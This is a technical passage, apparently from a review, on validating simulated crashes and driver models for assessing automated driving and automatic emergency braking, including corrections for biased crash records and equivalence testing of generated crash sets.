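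| Perception through image growth, or only its threshold | Responds too fast when the car ahead is far away |
| Time to move the foot between pedals | Brakes about 0.2 s sooner |
| Value of learning something new | Almost no change in these scenarios |

Several of these changes made the simulated driver safer and less human. Letting it consider ten times as many plans had a similar effect, cutting collisions at the medium angle from 82.3% to 51.6%. In this model, drivers crash partly because they can consider only a few plans in the time they have.

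Waymo, which runs robotaxis in the United States and employs four of the study's seven researchers, uses the model to assess its own vehicles, calling it ReD ("reference driver"). Waymo (2026) describes it as a benchmark for a careful and competent human, and says it can also represent a driver who anticipates risks and never enters the conflict. But Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to what typical participants did. If the reference driver crashes in four out of five medium-angle encounters, an ADS that also crashes in most of them would meet the standard. Giving the reference driver more planning capacity would make the standard stricter. Researchers can use the data to find the most human-like setting, but not to decide how good a careful and competent driver ought to be. The research code is available under a non-commercial licence, so outsiders can at least examine these choices.

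The model is more convincing for simulating attentive road users. It does not represent distraction, and about one in ten of the Canadian participants showed no visible reaction before hitting the car that didn't stop. Analysts would have to add such drivers separately, as Bärgman and colleagues did with the 10% who never respond.

### BMW's stochastic cognitive model

BMW's stochastic cognitive model (SCM) is another theory-based driver simulation, built to assess automated driving. The simulated driver keeps adjusting as the situation develops, instead of carrying out one fixed manoeuvre. BMW has made the model openly available, but there is much less evidence on how well it matches human drivers. According to Schumann and colleagues, its developers' 2023 evaluation covers only a few collision-avoidance cases and mainly compares speed over time. An analyst would also want to know when the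 driver responds, whether the driver brakes or steers, and how often the manoeuvre fails, across many versions of each situation. A few matching speed curves can't show whether the agreement comes from the model's mechanism or from fitted settings.

### The case for learned road users

Real traffic usually involves more than two vehicles. Suppose an ADS slows down to let a car join the motorway. The driver behind moves to the next lane to get past, and a motorcyclist there has to brake. To find out whether the ADS has caused a dangerous situation, the analyst needs to simulate three other road users who respond to it and to one another. The driver in the active inference model assumes that the other vehicle will not react to the driver's actions, and Schumann and colleagues tested the model with only one other vehicle. To use the model at a busy roundabout, a developer would have to add the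 rules of priority, including how drivers negotiate when priority is unclear.

Learned road users get much of this from recordings. They can handle complicated road layouts, and they run faster because they don't search through a thousand plans whenever something surprising happens. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and think learned models could in principle replace their own. Learned road users are probably the better choice today for finding conflicts that an ADS creates in ordinary traffic.

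Learned models are less reliable once a conflict has begun. Schumann and colleagues tried one called ADAPT on the oncoming-car scenario, and it did not behave much like the human participants. They suspect that its training data contained too few critical situations. This was one model in one scenario, so the result doesn't rule out better learned models. Earlier, *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a driver model on each of 3,279 real lane changes and then put it into the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases.

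Learned road users are also harder to rely on when assessing an ADS, because their training data mostly show people reacting to other human drivers and contain the least about the conflicts that an ADS creates. If an ADS stops in the middle of a turn, as few people would, the data contain few examples of how the driver behind responds. The simulated driver might brake smoothly because drivers in the training data nearly always did. Recordings from robotaxis already on the road would help, because they show how people respond to an automated car.

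An analyst could also combine the two approaches by using learned road users as traffic until a conflict begins, then switching the drivers involved to a cognitive model, as long as the switch doesn't make their movements unrealistic. Schumann and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which a learned model supplies their simulated driver's predictions of what could happen next.

### From reconstructed crashes to real traffic

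Waymo's best-known simulations did not use either kind of reactive traffic on a large scale. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They ran 91 simulations, each replacing one vehicle with Waymo's ADS.

In 52 of these, the ADS replaced the driver whose unexpected move had led to the crash, and it avoided the crash every time. This is only weak evidence of how quickly it reacts, because a vehicle that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights doesn't start the crashes that speeding or red-light-running drivers started. In the other 39, the ADS replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided the crash in 82% of these and made it less severe in another 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle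 hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

These results are good evidence that the ADS would have avoided many crashes like the fatal ones in Chandler. They don't show how often it would cause other crashes, because every case started from a crash involving a human driver. The replay problem from the van example also applies, since a vehicle that approaches at a different speed may avoid the crash through timing alone.

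Deployment data can fill part of this gap, because they include every conflict that the ADS gets into, whoever caused it. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, and found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. For reductions this large, crashes caused by the ADS would have to be rare or confined to other types.

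Death rates are much harder to compare. At the national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths over that distance. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 250 million miles before an analyst could say with 95% confidence that its rate was below the national one. Developers also change the software during that time, so the early miles may have been driven by a version that is no longer in use.

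The large American study of AEB estimated a car's exposure to traffic from the number of times it was hit from behind. This would not work for an ADS, which can cause such crashes by braking unexpectedly. Suppose human-driven cars hit another car from behind 200 times and were hit from behind 200 times, while automated cars covering the same distance hit another car 100 times and were hit 400 times. Under the AEB method, the 400 would count as twice the exposure, and the rate of hitting other cars would appear to fall by 75%, although total crashes rose from 400 to 500. For an ADS, analysts have to use the distance driven and count both kinds of crash.

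Deployment data can also test the simulations. Before a system enters a new city, its developer could publish how often the simulation predicts that it will hit another vehicle, be hit from behind or brake unnecessarily. The developer could then compare these predictions with the actual rates over the first few million miles. The rate of being hit from behind is a particularly good test because the prediction depends on the simulated people as well as the ADS. If the real rate is twice the predicted one, the simulated drivers behind the ADS are probably too attentive.

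## Checking generated crashes against biased crash records

Developers can compare a prediction with real crash rates only once the system is on the road. Before that, they have to check the simulated crashes against records of past crashes, which leave out most of the mild ones. GIDAS, the German study that supplied the 103 seed crashes for the rear-end model, includes a crash only if it injured someone. A simulation counts any contact as a crash, even if a car only touches the one in front at walking pace.

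A perfect crash model would therefore produce milder crashes, on average, than those in GIDAS. It would fail a direct comparison with the GIDAS data, while a model that made crashes too severe could pass.

Bärgman and colleagues found no earlier method for handling this bias when validating simulated crashes, so they devised one. They estimated how likely a crash of each severity is to appear in GIDAS, then thinned out the simulated crashes according to those probabilities before comparing them with the GIDAS crashes.

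### Estimating what GIDAS leaves out

The correction starts from the assumption that 70% of rear-end crashes injure nobody. The main source is Knipling and colleagues (1992), who counted about 800,000 injuries in 2.8 to 3.25 million American rear-end crashes, including an estimate of unreported ones. If each injury came from a separate crash, 71% to 75% of the crashes injured nobody. The true share would be higher, because one crash can injure several people. But the 103 German crashes all happened away from junctions on roads with speed limits above 50 km/h, where harmless bumps in a queue are probably less common. The right figure for these roads could therefore be above or below 70%.

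The researchers also needed to know how severe the missing crashes are. The Swedish insurer Folksam had fitted recorders to cars, which gave delta-v for 912 people in frontal crashes, 43% of whom were uninjured. These data still lack the mildest crashes, because a crash was included only if repairs cost at least 50,000 kronor, or 70,000 from 2012.

Out of every 100 people in the Folksam data, 57 were injured. For 57 to be 30% of the total, the total has to be 190, so 90 uninjured people are missing. Bärgman and colleagues assumed that cheap repairs go with low delta-v and that crashes become rarer as delta-v rises. They added the missing people by hand at delta-vs up to about 10 km/h, until the uninjured group followed an exponential curve proportional to

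e^(−0.27 × delta-v).

On this curve, the number of crashes halves with every 2.6 km/h, and the average delta-v is 3.7 km/h.

They then added crashes with this distribution to the GIDAS crashes until 70% of the total had no injuries. For 103 injury crashes, that means about 240 assumed ones. They also gave more weight to crashes with minor injuries, which GIDAS under-records, and this lowered the mean delta-v by about 0.7 km/h. Finally, they looked for a smooth curve that would turn the enlarged set back into the original one. With delta-v in km/h, the best fit was

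probability of inclusion = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.15 − 0.388 × delta-v)).

At 5 km/h, the exponent is 4.15 − 1.94 = 2.21. Since e^2.21 is about 9.1, the probability is 1/10.1, or about 10%. At 10.7 km/h, the exponent is almost zero and the probability is 50%. At 20 km/h, the probability is 97%. These probabilities are relative, so a crash at 20 km/h is nearly as likely to be included as the most violent ones, but GIDAS investigators don't record 97% of all such crashes in Germany.

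To apply the correction, the analyst multiplies the number of simulated crashes at each delta-v by the probability that a crash at that delta-v is included in the records. In an invented example, a model generates 1,000 crashes.

| Delta-v | Generated | Probability of inclusion | Left for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 600 | 10% | 59 |
| 10.7 km/h | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| 20 km/h | 100 | 97% | 97 |
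| Mean delta-v | 8.2 km/h | | 12.5 km/h |

The analyst compares the mean of 12.5 km/h with GIDAS data. The full set of 1,000 crashes remains the baseline for assessing a safety system, because AEB must also handle mild crashes.

### How the two models compare with GIDAS

Bärgman and colleagues applied the correction to their causation model and to the simpler brake-light model.

| | Mean delta-v before correction | Mean delta-v after correction |
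|---|---|---|
| GIDAS | 17.84 km/h | – |
| Causation model | 13.63 km/h | 17.50 km/h |
| Brake-light model | 19.50 km/h | 22.55 km/h |

The correction reverses which model is closer to GIDAS. Without it, the brake-light model differs from GIDAS by 1.66 km/h and the causation model by 4.21 km/h. With it, the causation model is 0.34 km/h too low and the brake-light model is 4.71 km/h too high. The brake-light model's mean is suspicious even before the correction, because a set that is supposed to include harmless bumps should not be more severe than a set of injury crashes.

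The whole distributions show the same reversal. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions shrinks from 32 to 5.5 percentage points for the causation model but grows from 12 to 24 points for the brake-light model.

Even a perfect model would normally show a gap larger than 5.5 points. Drawing 103 crashes at random from such a model would typically produce a gap of about 8 points by chance alone. The agreement is probably this close because the simulated crashes start from the same 103 crashes they are compared with, so both sets share many accidental features of that small sample.

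The researchers also used injury risk curves to calculate the expected share of people injured at each level.

| | MAIS1+ | MAIS2+ | MAIS3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIDAS | 37.1% | 4.12% | 0.77% |
| Causation model, before correction | 32.3% | 3.26% | 0.64% |
| Causation model, after correction | 36.5% | 4.12% | 0.82% |
| Brake-light model, after correction | 42.8% | 6.98% | 1.70% |

After correction, the causation model is within 2% of GIDAS for MAIS1+ and MAIS2+ and 6% too high for MAIS3+. The brake-light model is too high by about 15% at MAIS1+, 69% at MAIS2+ and 120% at MAIS3+. The article's text gives the MAIS2+ figure as 29%, but the shares in its table give 69%.

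The shares in all four rows come from applying the same injury curves to delta-v, and none uses the injuries that GIDAS recorded, so they are less independent than they look. The comparison is still useful because it gives more weight to severe crashes than the mean delta-v does. The corrected causation model has a slightly lower mean delta-v than GIDAS but more expected serious injuries, presumably because it produces somewhat too many crashes at the highest delta-vs.

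The uncorrected shares of more serious injuries were 13% to 21% too low. Bärgman and colleagues had expected the curves for these injuries to make a separate correction unnecessary, since mild crashes cause few of them. But mild crashes still add to the number of people involved, which lowers the share.

### How much depends on the assumed crashes

Raising the assumed share of crashes without injury from 55% to 85% changes the causation model's corrected mean by about 2.6 km/h. Bärgman and colleagues call the correction relatively insensitive to this share, but call the smaller effect of changing the glance data relatively large. If the share were well below 70%, the causation model's crashes would look too mild, and the model's advantage over the brake-light model would shrink.

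The shape of the curve at the lowest delta-vs matters much less. The researchers made 18 versions in which they randomly changed their hand-added numbers by up to 30%, and the mean moved by less than 0.2 km/h. The correction discards most of these very mild crashes anyway.

The upper part of the curve seems high. It implies that 97% of rear-end crashes with a delta-v of 20 km/h injure someone. According to the injury curves, only about 37% of people in the striking cars would be injured in the GIDAS crashes, which have a mean delta-v of nearly 18 km/h. Both figures could be right if someone in the struck car is usually hurt. The Folksam data can't show whether the 97% is right because they cover frontal crashes of every kind. If many crashes at 20 km/h injure nobody, the correction should remove more of them, and the corrected means of both models would rise.

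### Comparing each real crash with its own variants

A model can match the overall distribution of crashes while generating the wrong crash from every seed. Suppose one real crash had a delta-v of 10 km/h and another had 30 km/h. If the model generates a 30 km/h crash from the first crash's seed and a 10 km/h crash from the second's, the generated and real delta-v distributions are identical.

Bärgman and colleagues therefore introduced a percentile test. For each seed, they ranked the generated crashes by delta-v and found where the real crash would fall. One real crash, with a delta-v of about 23 km/h, was at the 73rd percentile, meaning it was more severe than 73% of the crashes the causation model generated from it.

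A single crash's percentile means little, because a slightly different glance could have made that crash milder or more severe. If the model is right, though, the 103 real crashes should be spread evenly over the percentiles. Each of ten equal bands should then contain about ten crashes, although chance could easily put anywhere from 4 to 16 in a band.

For the causation model, too many real crashes fell between the 60th and 90th percentiles, and too few below the 40th, for an even spread. This pattern persisted when the researchers changed the width of the percentile bands. The real crashes thus tended to be more severe than the model's variants of them, which the overall distributions did not show.

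Part of the pattern may arise simply because the real crashes are all injury crashes, while the generated variants include harmless ones. Suppose the 1,000 crashes in the earlier table all came from one seed, and the real crash had a delta-v of 10.7 km/h. Before correction, 60% of the variants are milder and 10% are more severe, so the real crash falls between the 60th and 90th percentiles. After correction, 19% are milder and 32% are more severe, so the real crash is near the middle.

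Even with a perfect model, too many real crashes would therefore fall at high percentiles unless the analyst first corrected each seed's variants. Bärgman and colleagues do not report making this correction. Until someone repeats the test with it, it is unclear how much of the misfit comes from the model and how much from the selection of crashes for GIDAS.

Selection doesn't explain the brake-light model's poor fit. About 40% of its 68 seeds fell in the lowest fifth of the percentiles, roughly 27 crashes where one would expect 14. Some real crashes were milder than every variant the model generated. Selection pushes real crashes towards the high percentiles, so correcting for it would make the fit look even worse.

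### Selecting injury crashes twice

The overall correction treats the simulated crashes as a sample of all rear-end crashes. But every seed is an injury crash, so situations that nearly always end in a minor crash without injuries are rare among the seeds. How well the seeds represent real traffic therefore also affects the correction, although the researchers set that question aside.

Under the correction's assumptions, 30% of crashes have the GIDAS mean of 17.8 km/h and 70% have a mean of 3.7 km/h, so the mean for all crashes is about 8 km/h. The causation model's uncorrected mean is 13.63 km/h, so by this standard the model generates far too few mild crashes. This shortage barely affects the comparison with GIDAS because the correction removes most mild crashes first. The match after correction is therefore evidence about crashes severe enough to injure someone, but provides little evidence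 about the mild crashes that make up most of the total.

Selecting twice also distorts the comparison. In an extreme example, 1,000 real crashes happen in slow traffic at a delta-v of 5 km/h, and 100 happen in fast traffic at 20 km/h. At the probabilities above, GIDAS would contain about 99 of the mild crashes and 97 of the severe ones, with a mean delta-v of 12.4 km/h. A perfect model that starts from these crashes reproduces the same mixture. Applying the correction to that mixture leaves about 10 mild crashes and 95 severe ones, which raises the mean to 18.6 km/h and makes the perfect model appear to overestimate mean delta-v by about 6 km/h.

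The real error is smaller because each seed generates crashes over a range of delta-vs. An analyst could avoid the error by applying the correction to each seed's variants separately and then weighting all seeds equally again. Severe seeds would no longer gain extra weight, so the causation model's corrected mean would probably fall below 17.50 km/h, and its true shortfall may be larger than 0.34 km/h.

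To estimate the benefit of AEB in all crashes, the analyst would instead give more weight to seeds whose variants are less likely to be included in GIDAS. A seed whose variants have a 20% chance of inclusion on average would count as five crashes, and one with an 80% chance would count as 1.25.

### How demanding the test was

The cars' masses, their initial speeds and the lead car's motion all come from the crashes used for validation. Comparing the simulated crashes with GIDAS therefore mainly tests the following driver's response. A match can't show that the model would produce realistic speeds or gaps by itself.

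Even so, a model could easily have failed this test, as the brake-light model did. Researchers could test more than the driver's response by starting the model from ordinary traffic conflicts and checking whether it predicts both how many end in a crash and how severe those crashes are.

The comparison between the two models is also flawed, because Bärgman and colleagues ran the brake-light model on only 68 seeds but compared its mean with 17.84 km/h, the mean of all 103 GIDAS crashes. The 35 excluded crashes, in which the lead car was stationary or didn't brake, may have been more or less severe than the rest.

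The flaw is unlikely to explain the brake-light model's poor result. For the 68 real crashes to have a mean of 22.55 km/h, the other 35 would need a mean of

(103 × 17.84 − 68 × 22.55) ÷ 35 ≈ 8.7 km/h.

That would be surprisingly mild for a group that includes collisions with stationary cars on fast roads. The percentile test, which compares each real crash only with its own variants, supports the same conclusion. The researchers also added non-responding drivers to the causation model but not to the brake-light model, whose crashes would otherwise have been even more severe. Still, comparing both models with the same 68 crashes would give a better estimate of the difference.

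### Errors in the reconstructed crashes

The GIDAS crashes are also an imperfect standard. Bärgman and colleagues consider the delta-v estimates reasonably good, but initial speeds and braking are based largely on assumptions. Wu warns that a reconstruction may reflect these assumptions and the software more than the real crash.

Errors in speed can grow during the simulation. In the earlier example of the driver looking at a phone, the closing speed was 10 m/s and the delta-v about 11 km/h. Suppose the investigator had estimated 12 m/s. Looming would reach the threshold at a gap of 60 m instead of 50 m. During the remaining 4 s of the glance and the 0.5 s response, the gap would shrink by 54 m, leaving 6 m for braking. At 6 m/s², the closing speed at impact would be

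√(12² − 2 × 6 × 6) = √72 ≈ 8.5 m/s,

which gives a delta-v of about 15 km/h. An error of 20% in the closing speed has raised the simulated delta-v by 34%, while the recorded delta-v stays the same.

If the errors were random, some seeds would produce crashes that were too severe and others too mild, so the averages might hardly change. A mistake that many investigators share is more harmful. For example, if they often assume that a speeding driver kept to the limit, the simulated crashes will tend to be too mild, which could also contribute to the uneven percentiles. Reconstruction errors could instead hide faults in the driver model. Speeds recorded in the cars would help separate these possibilities, but few crashes have such recordings for both vehicles.

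### The same bias in learned generators

Biased records can distort both the training and the testing of a learned generator. Wu points out that everyday driving data contain too few severe crashes, while in-depth crash databases contain too many.

Training on one part of the data and testing on the rest, the usual check in machine learning, would not reveal the problem. A generator trained on 80% of the rear-end crashes in GIDAS could match the other 20% perfectly and still leave out the 70% of rear-end crashes that injure nobody, because both parts lack them.

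That matters for estimates about all crashes, but not for estimates about injury crashes alone. Suppose AEB avoids 95% of the crashes without injury and 60% of those with injury. It then avoids 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5% of all crashes. A generator trained on GIDAS would give 60%, the figure for injury crashes, which is much too low for all crashes.

Scoring a generator against biased records can also lead to a worse generator. Automatically selecting the rear-end model with the smaller uncorrected distance from GIDAS would favor the brake-light model, and a network trained to reduce that distance would learn to avoid mild crashes, even realistic ones. The analyst should therefore discard some generated crashes, based on their probability of inclusion in the records, before computing the score, as Bärgman and colleagues did before their comparison. These probabilities must be set separately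 for each type of crash. For example, a low-speed collision with a pedestrian is more likely to injure someone than a low-speed collision with another car.

Another option is to weight each training crash by 1 divided by its probability of inclusion. A GIDAS crash at 5 km/h would then count about ten times and one at 20 km/h about once. But the few recorded crashes at 5 km/h all injured someone, and they may differ in other ways from the harmless crashes they would have to represent. Very large weights would also let one or two badly reconstructed crashes heavily influence the generator.

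Biased records affect predictions of crash frequency as well. At the most dangerous of the Leeds intersections, the learned model of Liu and colleagues predicted 4.25 crashes a year, while police had recorded 2.67. But the model predicts contacts between vehicles, and police don't hear about all of these. Bärgman and colleagues cite an American estimate by Blincoe and colleagues (2023) that about 60% of crashes without injury and 30% of non-fatal injuries go unreported. If 70% of crashes injure nobody and the same rates apply to crashes, police would record

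0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 70% = 49%

of them. The true number at the intersection would then be about 5.4 a year, and the model's prediction would be too low instead of too high. Reporting in Leeds may differ, but the example shows that a prediction within the confidence interval of police records isn't necessarily close to the number of crashes that happened.

Wu and colleagues offer their combined rear-end data, which cover the full range of severity, as a benchmark for other generators. It is a better benchmark than GIDAS alone, but it depends on how they weighted German and American crashes, and a generator trained on GIDAS would be tested partly on its own training data.

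A more demanding check would compare the same set of generated crashes with GIDAS, CISS and the Folksam data. These datasets leave out mild crashes by different rules, so each comparison would need its own correction. If a generator produces too many violent crashes, an error in one correction could hide the fault, but the fault would be much less likely to stay hidden in all three comparisons.

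## Deciding whether generated crashes are similar enough

Simulated crashes always differ somewhat from recorded ones, so the analyst has to decide how much difference is acceptable. Many researchers decide with a significance test, which gives the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two populations were identical. If that probability is below 5%, they call the difference significant.

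The result depends heavily on the number of crashes. Suppose delta-v has a standard deviation of 10 km/h. With n real and m simulated crashes, a difference between the two means becomes significant at about

1.96 × 10 × √(1/n + 1/m) km/h.

With 10,000 crashes in each set, this is 0.28 km/h, which is too small to matter for almost any purpose. With 30 real crashes and 10,000 simulated ones, it is 3.6 km/h, so an error of 3 km/h would often go unnoticed. Running a million simulations would not help, because there would still be only 30 real crashes. A developer who wants a simulator to pass therefore has a reason to compare it with as few real crashes as possible.

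Wu and colleagues warned in their 2023 study of lead cars that a non-significant result does not mean that two datasets have the same distribution.

### Setting a tolerated range

*Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation* (Wu, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of practical equivalence, a method already well established in medicine. The analyst has to show that any difference is too small to matter.

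1. Choose the metrics that matter most for the system under assessment. For AEB, these might include delta-v and braking, but not sideways movement.
2. For each metric, choose how to measure the difference, and set a range of differences that would be negligible for the assessment.
3. Estimate the difference with its uncertainty, and accept the metric only if the whole 95% interval lies within the range.
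4. Combine the results using a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring every metric to pass.

In step 3, the researchers fit several standard probability distributions to each dataset and keep the one that predicts the data best. They then draw many plausible versions of the two fitted distributions and calculate the difference for each pair. The 95% interval is the shortest range that contains 95% of these differences.

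Suppose the tolerated range for mean delta-v is ±2 km/h. The two kinds of test can then disagree.

| Estimated difference | 95% interval | Significant? | Practically equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km/h | 0.5 to 1.5 | yes | yes |
| 1 km/h | −2 to 4 | no | not shown |
| 4 km/h | 3 to 5 | yes | no |

The analyst needs more data in the second row, but in the third the generator needs correcting and more data would not help. Both cases count as failures, so the interval is worth reporting with the verdict to show which one occurred.

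A small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass instead of easier. Crashes generated by the 2024 rear-end model had a mean delta-v only 0.34 km/h below that of 103 real crashes. If the standard deviation were 10 km/h, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2.3 to 1.6 km/h, which is too wide to confirm equivalence within 2 km/h. This calculation is rough because it treats the two sets as independent, although the simulated crashes start from the real ones.

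Wu and colleagues demonstrated the method on 866 reconstructed German crashes and 5,000 they had generated, which they first adjusted for the mild crashes missing from GIDAS. The delta-v distributions were not significantly different (p = 0.17), but they failed the equivalence test. The share of crashes with a delta-v of at least 15 km/h was between 0.91 and 1.06 times as large in the German set, which extends beyond the tolerated range of 0.95 to 1.05. The lead car's hardest braking differed significantly but passed the equivalence test. The demonstration explains the method well, but it is weak evidence about the two datasets because the researchers chose the tolerances only for illustration. They deliberately made those for delta-v strict so that the two tests would disagree.

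### Same mean, different benefit

A test can be correct and still compare the wrong property of the crashes. The AEB from the earlier example, whose sensors need an extra 0.3 s to recognise the car ahead, can prevent crashes at closing speeds up to 58 km/h. Two invented datasets of 100 crashes have the same mean closing speed.

| | Closing speeds | Mean | Avoided by AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 100 crashes at 54 km/h | 54 km/h | 100% |
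| Dataset B | 50 at 36 km/h and 50 at 72 km/h | 54 km/h | 50% |

A test of the means would show no difference between the datasets, so the analyst needs to compare the share of crashes above 58 km/h, which is zero in one and half in the other.

Comparing whole distributions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the effect of a difference on the estimated benefit depends on where in the distribution it occurs. Wu gives an example using the time to collision at the moment a driver starts to brake. Two synthetic datasets have the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, since the largest difference between each one's cumulative distribution and that of a reference set is 10 percentage points. One dataset differs most in urgent situations, where AEB is likely to intervene, and the other in relaxed situations, where the difference hardly affects the estimated benefit.

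### Giving more weight to the crashes that matter

*Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios* (Wu, Sander and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by dividing each metric into bins. The researchers choose the boundaries so that each bin contains an equal share of the reference crashes, then count how many generated crashes fall into the same bins. Each bin has a weight for its importance to the system. They calculate two numbers:

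- θ, the largest value of weight × |generated share − reference share| ÷ reference share in any bin
- Θ, the sum of weight × |generated share − reference share| over all bins.

They illustrate the calculation of θ with the shares and weights below. The last column gives the corresponding terms of Θ.

| Bin | Reference share | Generated share | Weight | Weighted relative difference | Weighted absolute difference |
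|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 20% | 16% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 20% | 18% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 20% | 26% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.048 |

Here θ is 0.24, from bin 5, and Θ is 0.11. The generated share is 2 percentage points off in both bin 1 and bin 2, but the error in bin 1 counts ten times as much.

To find the weights for an AEB system, Wu and colleagues simulate the reference crashes again with AEB. For each bin, they calculate the average risk that the driver of the struck car still suffers at least a moderate injury (MAIS2+), counting avoided crashes as zero risk. The weight is

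(average risk + 0.0001) ÷ (0.02 + 0.0001).

A bin with a remaining risk of 2% has a weight of 1, and one with a risk of 4% has a weight of about 2. If AEB prevents every crash in a bin, the weight is 0.005.

The researchers tolerate a θ of up to 0.10 and a Θ of up to 0.05. In a bin with a reference share of 20%, the limit on θ allows a generated share of 18% to 22% if the weight is 1, but only 19% to 21% if the weight is 2. The limit on Θ rules out some errors that are spread over several bins. If four such bins with a weight of 1 are each off by 2 percentage points, θ is 0.10, which is just within its limit, but Θ is 0.08, which is too high.

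These weights are suitable for estimating how many injuries remain with AEB, but less so for estimating how many it prevents. Suppose AEB prevents every crash in two bins, and the injury risk without AEB is 0.5% in one and 3% in the other. If a generator wrongly moves 100 crashes from the first bin to the second, the estimated number of prevented injuries rises by 2.5. Both bins have almost no weight, so the test would miss the error. Analysts can choose another weight function, and Wu and colleagues mention the reduction in injury risk as one possible basis.

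### Testing three sets of crashes for AEB

For a case study, Wu and colleagues drew 200 crashes at random from the 5,000 they had generated, to match the size of a typical real dataset. They wanted at least 40 reference crashes per bin, so they used five bins. AEB prevented 159 of the 200 crashes.

They compared this reference set with the 866 German crashes, first as recorded and then weighted to match the reference distribution of injury risk. They also tested 7,888 crashes generated with BMW's stochastic cognitive model (SCM). For these, they took the lead car's motion and the starting distance from each of the 5,000 crashes, used the SCM to control the following car, and ran each case 2,000 times.

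The four metrics were the struck driver's injury risk, the hardest braking by each of the two cars, and the no-return time, after which even braking at 9 m/s² could not prevent the crash. The table gives the 95% interval for θ, which had to stay below 0.10.

| Metric | German crashes | German crashes, weighted | SCM crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury risk | 0.48–0.58 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.26–0.41 |
| No-return time | 0.30–0.39 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.04–0.20 |
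| Lead car's hardest braking | 0.02–0.05 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.22–0.30 |
| Following car's hardest braking | 0.07–0.17 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.21–0.34 |
| Metrics that passed on both θ and Θ | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The unweighted German crashes failed mainly because they were too severe, as expected from a database of injury crashes. After weighting, they passed on every measure. Passing on injury risk is weak evidence of similarity because the weighting targeted it. Passing on no-return time and the following car's braking is better evidence, since the crashes failed on both before weighting and the weighting targeted neither. But Wu and colleagues had used German crashes to build the 5,000 generated ones, so the two sets were already related. The reference set is also simulated, so a dataset can match it and share its errors.

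The SCM crashes included too few severe ones and too many in which the lead car braked hard. The cause could be the driver model or the small number of runs. Only 651 of the 5,000 cases produced any crash. If a case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash in each run, there is an 82% chance that 2,000 runs produce none and the case is missing from the dataset. Wu and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as evidence against the SCM. Whatever the cause, a developer would be wrong to use these 7,888 crashes to assess AEB.

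The researchers also checked how often the test rejects a good dataset. They drew 1,000 new sets of 866 crashes from the same 5,000 and tested each set. On injury risk, 87% had an acceptable θ, and nearly all passed on the other measures. A perfect generator would thus have about a 13% chance of failing on injury risk. The check does not measure how often a generator with an unacceptable error would pass.

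The narrow intervals deserve some caution because there are only 200 reference crashes. If the analyst counted crashes, a share of 20% would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, or 14% of the share, which is more than the tolerated difference in a bin with a weight of 1. Fitting smooth distributions makes the estimate more precise, but only if the chosen shape is right. The shape is most likely to be wrong for severe crashes, where there are few data and the weights are highest.

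The method also tests each metric separately, which Wu and colleagues warn can make it too strict. Separate tests can also make it too lenient. Suppose half of all crashes happen at high speed, half of all crashes happen on wet roads, and AEB fails only at high speed on a wet road. If speed and road condition are unrelated, AEB fails in 25% of crashes. If every high-speed crash happens on a wet road, it fails in 50%. A generator could therefore match the proportions of high-speed and wet-road crashes exactly and still produce the wrong AEB failure rate.

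### How researchers score learned generators

Researchers usually score learned generators by the realism of individual scenarios, the distance between distributions and the collision rate. Peng and colleagues used several such scores for CrashSim, including how often vehicles left the road, which part of the tested car was hit, and how closely the mix of crash types matched that of real crashes. CrashSim came closer to real crashes than the two other generators they tested, which is a good reason to prefer it to those two, but it may still not be good enough to assess a safety system.

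Realism scores can reveal impossible crashes. Wu and colleagues also recommend checking that speeds, accelerations and changes in acceleration are plausible before running an equivalence test. But neither check shows whether the generated crashes as a whole are representative.

Distribution distances contain more information about the estimated benefit. Total variation distance, in effect the share of crashes in the wrong category, puts a limit on the error:

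largest error in the avoidance rate = distance × (highest avoidance rate − lowest avoidance rate).

The distance for CrashSim was 9.3%, measured over five broad categories of crash. If AEB avoided between 10% and 60% of the crashes in each category, the error in CrashSim's mix of categories could change the overall avoidance rate by at most 9.3% × 50 = 4.7 percentage points. A developer who could tolerate an error of 5 points could accept this mix.

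The limit applies only if the generated crashes in each category are as easy to avoid as the real ones. Peng and colleagues also compared 16 narrower crash types using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures on a logarithmic scale how far two distributions are from their average. This divergence is useful for ranking generators but harder to convert into an error in the estimated benefit of AEB.

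The meaning of a collision rate depends on the generator. A high rate for CounterScene means that steering the generator toward collisions works, while the rate for NeuralNDE should match the real-world rate. Either generator could reach the desired rate and still produce the wrong kinds of crashes.

Equivalence testing could add a pass threshold to these scores. It needs only the generated speeds, distances and braking, so researchers can apply it to a neural network as easily as to a driver model. For instance, they could test the rear-end crashes in nuCrash, the dataset made with CrashSim, against those of Wu and colleagues. A failure would not necessarily mean that CrashSim is a poor generator, because nuCrash has no real-world weights for individual scenarios.

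### When to trust a generator that passes

Suppose an opaque generator passes the test for one AEB system, and a developer wants to assess a new version that brakes later. Different crashes will remain, so the weights will also differ. The developer can rerun the reference crashes with the new AEB and repeat the test. If the generator passes again, the developer can reasonably use it to estimate the new version's benefit without knowing how the network works.

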